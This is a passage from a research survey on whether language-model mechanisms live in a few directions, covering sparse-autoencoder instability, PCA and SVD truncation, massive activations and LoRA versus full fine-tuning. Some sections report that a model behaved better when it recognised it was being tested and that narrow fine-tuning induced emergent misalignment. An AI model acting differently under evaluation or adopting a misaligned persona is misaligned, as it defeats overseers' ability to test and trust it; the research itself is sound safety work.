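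One reason for the extra dimensions is resolution. A single direction would have to fit 150 distinguishable values along one line, which requires either very large activations or very small gaps. The other reason is what the model does with the count next. An attention head compares the count $i$ with the line width $k$ by multiplying a reading of one by a reading of the other. If each were a single number, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. It would keep rising with $i$ and could never peak just before the end of the line. On a circle, the head can rotate one representation relative to the other. In the simplest two-dimensional version, the score is

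$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

which is highest when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width, whatever the width is. Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the head's weights. Before it, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, those for counts slightly below the width lined up almost perfectly.

The last step, late in the model, is simpler. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Using that boundary amounts to reading a single direction. On real text, it separated line breaks from other positions with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the same behaviour can need six dimensions at one stage and little more than one at another.

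Like the circle, the character curve is stronger evidence against single directions than against low rank, since even six or eight dimensions are a tiny share of the model's thousands. The distributed view needs other evidence, such as computations shared by many components. The line-breaking study provides some, since several attention heads each contribute part of the curve. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs.

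### When several descriptions fit equally well

Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count as ten sparse-autoencoder features, a six-dimensional subspace, a curve and a set of 150 probes. They regard these as complementary views of one object, and prefer the curve because it makes the later steps easier to follow. In other cases the descriptions fit together less well, and supporters of the summary view base their main argument on those cases.

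Suppose we approximate activations as $h \approx Vz$, where the columns of $V$ are directions and $z$ holds the values along them. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$Vz = (VR)(R^{-1}z)$$

so the directions $VR$ reconstruct the activations exactly as well. Joshi and colleagues use speech and music as an illustration. If one direction stands for speech and a perpendicular one for music, we could rotate both by 45 degrees. An input that contains only speech would then have a value of about 0.7 along each new direction, and neither direction would mean "speech" any more. The quality of the fit is no help in choosing between the two pairs.

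Sparse autoencoders give a partial basis for choosing between the two pairs, because they are trained to produce descriptions with few active entries. The original pair needs one entry for pure speech and the rotated pair needs two. If sparsity fully determined the features, training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. In a smaller model, with nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own units.

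Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Most features turned up either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Although they rarely recur individually, the subspace they span does, which suggests that autoencoders from different runs learn different directions within the same subspace. However, that subspace has an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, and subspaces that large overlap heavily even by chance. Still, given these results, the summary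 view has a weaker case against stable features and subspaces than against single directions in general.

Causal tests narrow the possible explanations further, but don't always leave only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations. One network computed the exclusive-or of two inputs using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

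- Eighty-five different subnetworks computed the function perfectly on their own.
- Each of these allowed, on average, 536 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates.
- Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's variables to neurons that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

One objection is that exclusive-or has only four distinct inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. The experiments partly support this, since networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. But enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of subnetwork readings from 38 to 910,000. The full enumeration is impossible in a language model, so we don't know which effect is stronger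 when a network is both very large and trained on very varied data.

Joshi and colleagues use the language of causal inference to make the general point that evidence usually leaves several possible explanations. These form an equivalence class, meaning a set of explanations that no available observation or intervention can tell apart. They rank evidence on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, with associations (such as decodability) at the bottom, then the average effects of interventions (such as control), then counterfactuals about what would have happened on one particular input.

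Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for neural networks than in medicine, because researchers can rerun exactly the same input with one value changed. The difficulty is choosing which value to change. The question "Would the model have complied if it had not taken the request to be harmful?" has a definite answer only once we know which change to the activations corresponds to not taking the request to be harmful, and different decompositions of the activations give different changes.

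How much this matters depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, any invertible linear remixing of the directions is harmless for a yes-or-no classifier. Steering requires only the correct subspace for a concept, but editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires the individual components.

Hu and colleagues focus on a different gap, between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In the zebra finch, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird singing, yet after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupted other circuits, so its effect didn't reliably show what the region itself does. Similarly, in a language model, Engels and colleagues' intervention on the weekday circle showed that the starting day's position matters, but not whether the next step was rotation or base-10 addition. Hu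 and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is thought to perform, then working out which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same. Feucht and colleagues' transfers between months and addition are tests of this kind, since only the addition hypothesis predicts an answer of 14.

### The pragmatic reply

If several descriptions fit equally well, one response is to choose between them by usefulness instead of asking which is true. Paulo and Belrose say that a sparse autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue from the philosophy of science that complex systems seldom have one correct division into parts, just as a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule without any of these being the only correct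 level for describing the mechanism. They would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A direction that only correlates with behaviour would fail this standard.

The most influential statement of the position is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the company's interpretability team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, presented the change as a move towards work that researchers can check on today's models. The team now measures progress by proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, but came to think that scores on these measures revealed little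 about what the method was useful for.

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team concluded that "partial understanding sufficed".

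Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the steering example, the 8% could be the rate at which the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or the vector could have caused some of the misbehaviour by another route. These readings have different implications for deployment, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Google DeepMind describes ruling out side effects as a core part of such work, and it also accepts testable mechanistic claims as proxy tasks in their own right.

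So the pragmatists and their critics disagree less than they seem to. Non-uniqueness is mostly harmless when a description is used under the same conditions in which it was tested. It becomes a practical problem when someone relies on the description for untested inputs, because explanations that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on those.

### Where the views make different predictions

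The following predictions could each turn out to be false, and a failure would count against at least one of the views.

1. If the mechanism lies in a few large directions, keeping those and discarding the rest should barely change what later layers compute. The distributed view predicts that some of the smaller directions matter as much or more.

2. If a model learns a new behaviour through a few directions, a low-rank version of the weight change should reproduce the behaviour. This would fail if training produced full-rank changes and the behaviour deteriorated as researchers reduced the rank.

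3. A steering vector that belongs to the mechanism should also matter when nobody is steering. Its natural values should predict the behaviour, and ablating it should weaken the behaviour. On the summary view, we should often find vectors that steer well and fail both tests.

4. A search for the subspace that holds a particular variable should succeed only in networks that compute with that variable. If it also succeeds in untrained networks, a possibility raised by a theorem on nonlinear alignment, finding such a subspace is weak evidence of mechanism.

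5. If readable features carry the computation, a model that runs on them alone should keep nearly all its ability, even on difficult tasks. The distributed view predicts that the unreadable remainder does a good deal of the work.

6. A simplified model built from a few directions should predict the original on kinds of input that played no part in building it. Pragmatists have a stake here too: if uniqueness seldom matters, descriptions that do equally well on current tests should also do about equally well on new inputs.

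7. If the weights divide into simple parts, separate attempts to find them should largely agree, and the resulting description should survive a deliberate search for interventions that break it. Computations spread over several attention heads are a likely place for it to fail.

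## Whether the largest directions are the ones later layers use

PCA and truncated SVD both keep the largest components and discard the rest, but PCA measures size by how much activations vary along a direction, while SVD of a weight matrix measures it by how strongly the matrix amplifies the direction. How much a direction affects a later layer depends on both, as in the two-coordinate example, so either ranking can be wrong about which directions the layer uses. Experiments on trained networks show both rankings failing.

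### The last matrix before the prediction

The SVD ranking is easiest to test at the unembedding, because no later layer can compensate for a change there. The unembedding is the matrix that turns a language model's final activation into a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested whether changes that move the logits less also change the prediction less.

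Suppose a change to the final activation moves the score of token $t$ by $\delta_t$. The logit distance is the squared length of this movement,

$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2$$

after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were. The prediction change $K$ is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. For small changes, $K$ is close to the Fisher term,

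$$F = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t$$

which is half the variance of the score changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability $p_t$.

In Xu's example, the text is "She poured the milk into the", and a model might split its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raise the score of "cup" by $\varepsilon$ and lower that of "glass" by $\varepsilon$. Then $D = 2\varepsilon^2$. The weighted average change is zero, so $F = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\right) = \varepsilon^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the even split becomes roughly 88% to 12%. The same change to two improbable tokens also gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$, but $F$ is near 0. Raising both "cup" and "glass" by $\varepsilon$ gives these same values of $D$ and $F$, because the split between them stays even.

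Both measures add up squared changes in the log-odds between pairs of tokens. $D$ gives every pair the same weight, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs, nearly all of them between tokens that are unlikely to come next. $F$ weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens contribute much. Up to a constant, $D$ is also the squared length of the change under the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, which makes independent concepts perpendicular. That inner product therefore gives implausible tokens the same weight as plausible ones.

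Xu studied ten models with up to 8 billion parameters: seven from the open research series Pythia, one Llama and two Qwen. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, using 512 to compute averages and 1,024 to measure effects. Xu sorted each unembedding's singular directions by singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. Xu then ablated the whole subspace spanned by one band, replacing the final activation's component there with its average. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces with the same number of directions, and rescaled those changes to equal length.

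Changes in the bottom band, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, produced only 9% to 29% of the logit distance of random changes. But in every model, the average prediction change and increase in loss were several times as large as for random changes. In the two Qwen models, the prediction change was 3.5 and 4.1 times as large. Xu repeated the comparison at other positions, on program code and in instruction-tuned models, and found the same pattern in 55 of 56 combinations.

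To see where along the ranking this happens, Xu computed the consequence spectrum, which is the prediction change per unit of logit distance in each band $b$, relative to random changes:

$$C_b = \frac{\sum_x F_{xb} \,\big/ \sum_x D_{xb}}{\sum_x F^{\text{rand}}_{xb} \,\big/ \sum_x D^{\text{rand}}_{xb}}$$

The sums run over documents $x$. Over most of the spectrum, $C_b$ stays within about a factor of two of 1. It climbs steeply over the last few bands and reaches between 12 and 38 in the bottom one. This isn't just a result of dividing by a small number. A step along singular direction $i$ moves the scores by $\sigma_i$ times a fixed pattern $a_i$ over the vocabulary. Both $F$ and $D$ contain $\sigma_i^2$, which cancels and leaves

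$$\frac{F}{D} = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(a_i)$$

A direction scores highly only if the probable tokens differ along it.

### Why small directions can decide between two words

A direction has a small singular value when the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it, but a few words can still differ along it a good deal. Xu checked this by taking the difference between the output vectors of the two most probable tokens and computing the share of its squared length in the bottom band. A random direction would have 5% there, and the difference between the top two tokens had several times that. Most of the excess is common to frequent tokens in general. Pairs of tokens drawn according to their average probability had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the actual top two had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the probability-weighted pairs.

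If this explanation is right, the effect should vanish when no prediction is much more likely than the rest. Xu flattened the probabilities by dividing all the scores by 8 before converting them. The bottom band's effect on predictions then fell to between 9% and 30% of the effect of random changes, practically the same as for logit distance.

Xu also ran an interchange intervention, replacing one document's bottom-band component with that of another document, whose top token was the second-ranked token for the first. In nine of the ten models, the typical replacement closed 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random replacements closed. In the tenth, the larger Qwen model, the estimate was 13%, with an interval that included zero. Replacements from randomly chosen documents produced no such transfer, but on those documents the model usually gave both of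 the first document's top two tokens a negligible probability, so there was little preference between the two to transfer.

The effects behind these averages varied a good deal between documents. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band had more effect than random changes in 83% to 93% of documents. Its total prediction change was larger in only 47% to 68%, because the band moves the logits much less. In a typical document, the band and a random change had about the same effect on the loss, with a median difference between −0.13 and 0.02 nats (adding 0.69 nats to the loss halves the probability of the correct token). The tenth of documents with the largest differences accounted for 63% to 115% of the total difference; a figure above 100% means that the other documents had a negative total. These tend to be the documents in which the two leading candidate tokens differ mostly along the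 bottom band. So for most predictions, a description that left out the band would lose little more than one that left out random directions, but for a minority it would lose a lot.

There are also two reasons not to conclude that small directions matter more than large ones. The first is that ablating the top band also has a large effect. In nine of the ten models, it raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as ablating the bottom band, which raised it by 0.17 to 1.23. The top band affects the loss through large changes in the scores, whereas the bottom band does so through small changes in the relative scores of the relevant tokens.

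The second is that "small" here refers to the weights. Shortly before the final activation, the bottom band holds 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of the variance in activations, so a method that ranked directions by variance would not discard it first. At this point in the network, the result is evidence against truncated SVD of the weights, but much weaker evidence against PCA.

### What truncation costs

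Engineers often compress a model by keeping only the largest singular components of a weight matrix. Xu tried this on the unembedding, removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions without retraining. In every model and at every percentage, removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random ones. At 20%, the difference ranged from 0.11 to 1.24 nats.

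Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term for removing each one, measured once on the 512 documents set aside for averages. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% did 0.07 to 0.28 nats less damage than removing directions at random. These directions overlapped by at most 27% with those removed using the singular-value ranking.

A third method, adapted from an existing compression technique, did better still in most models. It minimises the error in the scores on typical activations, which extends the rule from the two-coordinate example, variance times squared reading weight, to a whole matrix. The method uses no information about which tokens are probable, so most of the harm from ordinary truncation seems to come from ignoring the activations. But per unit of logit distance, it still did more harm than random truncation in almost every model.

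### Two dimensions with 90% of the variance

The best-known failures of PCA involve a network's internal activations. Salfati (2026) applied PCA to the residual stream of GPT-2 in *Variance Is Not Importance*. After block 3, two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Salfati calls the result of keeping only those two catastrophic, but reports figures only for eight or more. Keeping eight directions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the model had lost most of its ability to predict text.

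Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance times the predictions' sensitivity to it, and that sensitivity is about equal across directions. Adding a little noise along each of the 768 directions had about the same effect on the predictions. But this measurement makes the result more puzzling, because if sensitivity is equal, importance depends only on variance, and the top two directions should be by far the most important.

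A second piece of evidence comes from Mistral 7B, a larger model with 4,096 dimensions. Salfati compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in a middle block with the 128 that best predicted the last block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 3%. Variance was therefore no better than chance at finding the predictive directions. This counts against using PCA to find them, but it doesn't show that networks keep high-variance and predictive directions separate.

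### Massive activations

GPT-2's two dominant directions probably come from a few extremely large entries in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that these entries, which they call massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. (They use "activation" for a single entry instead of the whole vector.) In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,000 and the median is about 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries they plotted for a short sentence were massive. These always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first position and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first position.

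Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such position is enough to dominate the whole text. Stack a text's activations into a matrix. Let $M$ be the squared length of the activation at the first position and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

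where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. Suppose a text has 256 positions, and the first activation is 50 times as long as each of the others. Then $M = 2{,}500$ and $R = 255$, so one direction holds at least 91% of the total squared length, even if the other 255 activations have nothing else in common. PCA subtracts the average first, which barely changes the result.

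A direction like this separates the first position from the rest, and its value there is nearly the same for every text. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive entries in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity. When they set them to their averages over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being present, but not on how they vary from one text to another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes their uniformity to the rescaling step before each component, which turns the activation at such a position into a nearly constant vector.

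*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the largest values in GPT-2 to coordinates 138, 378 and 447. The first MLP writes them there from the model's encoding of position 1, and attention heads in later layers read them through a fixed bias, so most heads attend to the first position by default. On average, later positions gave it 56% of their attention. This fell to 37% when Ran-Milo and colleagues set to zero the weights through which the heads read those three coordinates, while doing the same for three random coordinates had no effect. Later layers in GPT-2 therefore do use the largest directions, but mainly for a default that is the same regardless of the text's subject.

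How much the predictions depend on this default varies between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. Zeroing the massive entries raised perplexity on one data set from 5 to 26,000,000 in Mistral 7B, but only from 6.4 to 7.1 in Gemma-2-9B, and changed it by less than 1% in GPT-2. Either GPT-2's predictions depend little on these values, or later layers rebuild them.

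Massive activations also inflate the scores of sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, and about 97% in GPT-2. If it holds a share $w_1$ and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported figure by a factor of

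$$\frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890. An autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The same component accounts for some of the instability of autoencoder features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another training run, because each run built the giant component from different parts. Delisle and Tan then trained autoencoders with the component removed and added it back after training. In affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the most prominent features but not of features in general.

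Leaving out the first position is a simpler remedy, but it doesn't always work. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

If GPT-2's top two directions mostly reflect massive activations, each truncation is better judged by how much of the remaining variance it kept.

| Directions kept | Share of all variance | Share of variance outside the top two | Perplexity |
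|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | at most 50% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | at most 90% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | at most 99% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 100% | 47 |

The third column, calculated from Salfati's figures, makes the first row much less surprising, because discarding half of what distinguishes one text from another should do severe damage. The third row is harder to explain, because keeping a third of the directions and perhaps 99% of the remaining variance still tripled the perplexity. Some of that increase may come from the experiment's design, since Salfati apparently truncated every block from 3 to 8, which would let errors accumulate, and measured perplexity on only 16 short samples. But massive activations alone don't account for it, so some low-variance directions in GPT-2 probably matter.

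### Aligned and oblique networks

Large directions can miss the output even without massive activations. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that update a single state vector $x$ over time and produce an output $z = w \cdot x$ at each moment. This can be written as

$$z = \rho\,\|w\|\,\|x\|$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the readout weights $w$ and the state. Suppose the task requires an output of 1 and the state has length 10. If $w$ has length 0.1, then $\rho$ must be 1, and the state points along the readout. If $w$ has length 10, then $\rho$ must be 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees. In principle the network could shrink its state instead, but Schuessler and colleagues show that a recurrent network needs a sizeable state to stay stable in the presence of noise. They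 call the first kind of network aligned and the second oblique.

They trained both kinds of network to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on command. In the aligned network, the top two principal components reproduced the output with an $R^2$ of 0.99. In the oblique network, the top two gave an $R^2$ of only 0.005. Five components captured 90% of the variance in its activity, but it took eight to reproduce the output with an $R^2$ above 0.9. The oblique network's activity in the top two components rotated the same way for both commands, so anyone who plotted only those two would wrongly conclude that the output did too.

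However, the large components do affect later output. When Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the oblique network's state along them, the timing of the output shifted permanently. An equal push along the readout made the output jump much further at first, but it soon returned to its course. The large components sustain the rhythm that later output depends on, while small ones produce the output at any given moment. Whether the large directions are "used" therefore depends on whether we want to explain that rhythm or the output at a given moment.

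Recordings from monkeys' motor cortex show a milder version of the same contrast. In a task where the animals turned a pedal by hand, Schuessler and colleagues needed 70% to 80% as many principal components to recover the hand's velocity as to capture 90% of the neural variance. The ratio was 3% to 6% in the two largest data sets from experiments where a computer translated neural activity directly into cursor movement. PCA found the output easily in those experiments because the experimenters had chosen the readout themselves, usually from among the largest components.

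The argument about stability applies to recurrent networks and doesn't carry over to transformers. The nearest comparison for transformers is *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), which measured the angle between the output vector of the token a model predicts and the main directions in which its activations vary between prompts. Averaged over layers and over ten instruction-tuned models, the angle was between 84 and 87 degrees, depending on the prompts. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions makes an angle of about 87 degrees with any given ten-dimensional subspace, so an angle near this size would be expected by chance, though Guda takes it as a sign that models keep the readout separate from other variation. At the last layer, on questions with one-word answers, the angle fell to about 73 degrees, much smaller than chance would produce.

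Guda's interventions also show that large directions matter. Disrupting the directions of greatest variance changed the generated text immediately and often changed how the model interpreted the task. Disrupting the next group changed the text several tokens later. The model also needed the thousands of low-variance directions that remained.

### Few directions, chosen another way

These results count against choosing directions by size. They are weaker evidence on whether a small set of directions, chosen another way, could carry a particular behaviour. Xu never removed more than a fifth of the directions, so the truncation test doesn't show whether ten would be enough for any behaviour. Salfati kept only a few, but tested the same few on all text at once. Activations that are sparse but not low-rank would also fail that test.

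Variance can also be a reasonable guide if researchers choose carefully what varies. Gurnee and colleagues used PCA to find their subspace for counting characters, but they first averaged the activations for each count, which removed most of the variation unrelated to counting. The largest directions can be useful even in unfiltered data. They worked well when Wang and colleagues truncated attention outputs, and in a probe study discussed later, under causal search, the directions the model used had high variance. But truncation can appear harmless on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, as it did when researchers truncated the attention of models they had trained to match brackets.

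A high share of variance is therefore weak evidence for a few-direction description, and a low share is weak evidence against one.

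## Whether what training adds to the weights is low-rank

Researchers also look for a few directions that describe what training changes. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix before a period of training and $W_1$ is the same matrix after it, the weight change is $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. The SVD of $\Delta W$ splits it into rank-one pieces, each of which pairs a reading direction with a writing direction. If a few pieces were enough to account for a new behaviour, explaining the behaviour would mean explaining those few pairs.

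The claim that learning is "low-rank" can mean that a low-rank change to the weights is enough to teach a behaviour, that ordinary training makes a low-rank change, or that the components of an ordinary change with the largest singular values produce the learned behaviour. None of these implies the others, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

### LoRA and its ancestor

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, imposes the low rank in advance. It freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, whose product is the change:

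$$W_1 = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, so the rank of $BA$ can't exceed $r$. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adjusts $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$, which is 131,072 (0.8%) at rank 16 and 8,192 (0.05%) at rank one. A rank-one adapter reduces the layer's input to a single number and changes the layer's output along a single direction.

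The rank chosen for an adapter only sets an upper limit on the rank of the update. In *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, a 2026 study of microscope images, 24 models had rank-16 adapters on 224 matrices each. In the typical adapter, two singular values accounted for 90% of the sum of squared singular values.

LoRA grew out of work on intrinsic dimension. In 2018 Li and colleagues trained networks while confining the list of all parameters, $\theta$, to a small random subspace,

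$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and only the $d$ entries of $z$ can change. They called the smallest $d$ that works the intrinsic dimension. A digit classifier with about 200,000 parameters reached 90% of its normal performance with $d = 750$. Aghajanyan and colleagues later did the same for fine-tuning, and found that 200 numbers took the language model RoBERTa to 90% of its normal performance on a paraphrase test.

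A small intrinsic dimension doesn't imply that fine-tuning makes a low-rank change to the weights, though these results are often read that way. Each column of $P$ is a single direction in parameter space, but it changes every matrix in the network at once, generally at full rank. For example, multiplying a matrix by 1.1 moves the parameters along one direction, yet the change has the same rank as the matrix itself. This distinction matters in the modular-arithmetic study below.

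### Behaviours that fit into rank-one adapters

There is good evidence that a model can learn complex behaviour through low-rank changes to its weights. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They put a rank-one adapter on each of seven matrices in all 64 layers. These 448 adapters increased the number of parameters by less than 0.03%.

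| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23% | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so the lowest recovery figure is based on a difference of three problems.

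It is less clear whether the individual adapters are meaningful units. A language model used to label their activations rated 22% as having a single clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. When Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together, it found roughly 2,000 features, and 62% of those were clear. Even this minimal change therefore seems to carry more features than it has dimensions. Steering along the adapters' directions was inconclusive. It had no noticeable effect until the push exceeded 50 times the normal activation, and then the model began to backtrack constantly, writing "Wait" and similar words.

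Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as code with security holes, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced it by training a single rank-one adapter on data such as bad medical advice. In companion work, they extracted a direction from the activations of a rank-one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced misalignment. Ablating it reduced misalignment in the same fine-tune and in two others, so models that had learned the behaviour separately relied on a shared direction.

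But a small weight change can produce a behaviour without containing its mechanism. A rank-one adapter shifts the activations, and the frozen layers turn that shift into fluent, hostile answers. The adapter may fully capture what triggers these answers while revealing little about how the frozen layers produce them. It is also somewhat unclear how stable the trigger is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparently rapid realignment of such models largely to the length of the training responses, and finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the misalignment.

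### LoRA and full fine-tuning can learn different things

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different behavior from the same data, so LoRA adapters may not show what ordinary training does. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, either with rank-32 adapters or by updating every parameter. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. Over four training seeds, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Models trained on secure versions of the same code stayed near zero. The LoRA effect did not appear in one of the five seeds they ran in total.

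They also measured the direction in which each method moved the model's activations. They defined a "persona" direction as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones, then computed the cosine similarity between it and the shift caused by fine-tuning.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
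| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

These figures are from single runs. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it exaggerates a misaligned persona that the model already has. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill directly.

The change of sign in the last column is the least certain part of the result. The activations came from the same answers that defined the persona direction. On 200 unrelated answers, every fine-tune of the instruct model moved away from the persona, LoRA by −0.03 to −0.08 and full fine-tuning by −0.21. The order stayed the same, but LoRA no longer moved towards misalignment. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away almost as much as insecure code did, so that movement probably has little to do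 with the security holes.

Rank is also confounded with how far training went, because every rank-64 adapter fit its training data better than every rank-one adapter. Fit can't fully explain the result for full fine-tuning, which fit the data worse than LoRA and still produced almost no misalignment. But in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment stayed about the same across the same set of ranks. And when the training data was bad medical advice instead of code, both methods produced misalignment, in 25% of answers for LoRA and 22% for full fine-tuning. These results support the conclusion that a model can learn different things from the same data under the two methods, and that whether it does depends on the model and the data.

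The persona direction accounts for very little of the weight change, even in the LoRA runs. The part of the update that writes to it has 3.7 times the energy a random direction would get, which in a space of 5,120 dimensions is about 0.07% of the total. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which removes a whole persona subspace from published adapters, likewise reports that the subspace makes up a few thousandths of the update. Someone who ranked the adapter's components by size could easily miss the one that matters for safety.

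Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions" to the weights, which are large singular directions unlike any in the original weights, whereas full fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing directions. In one model, the intruder dimensions disappeared at rank 2,048, so the rank constraint seems to cause them.

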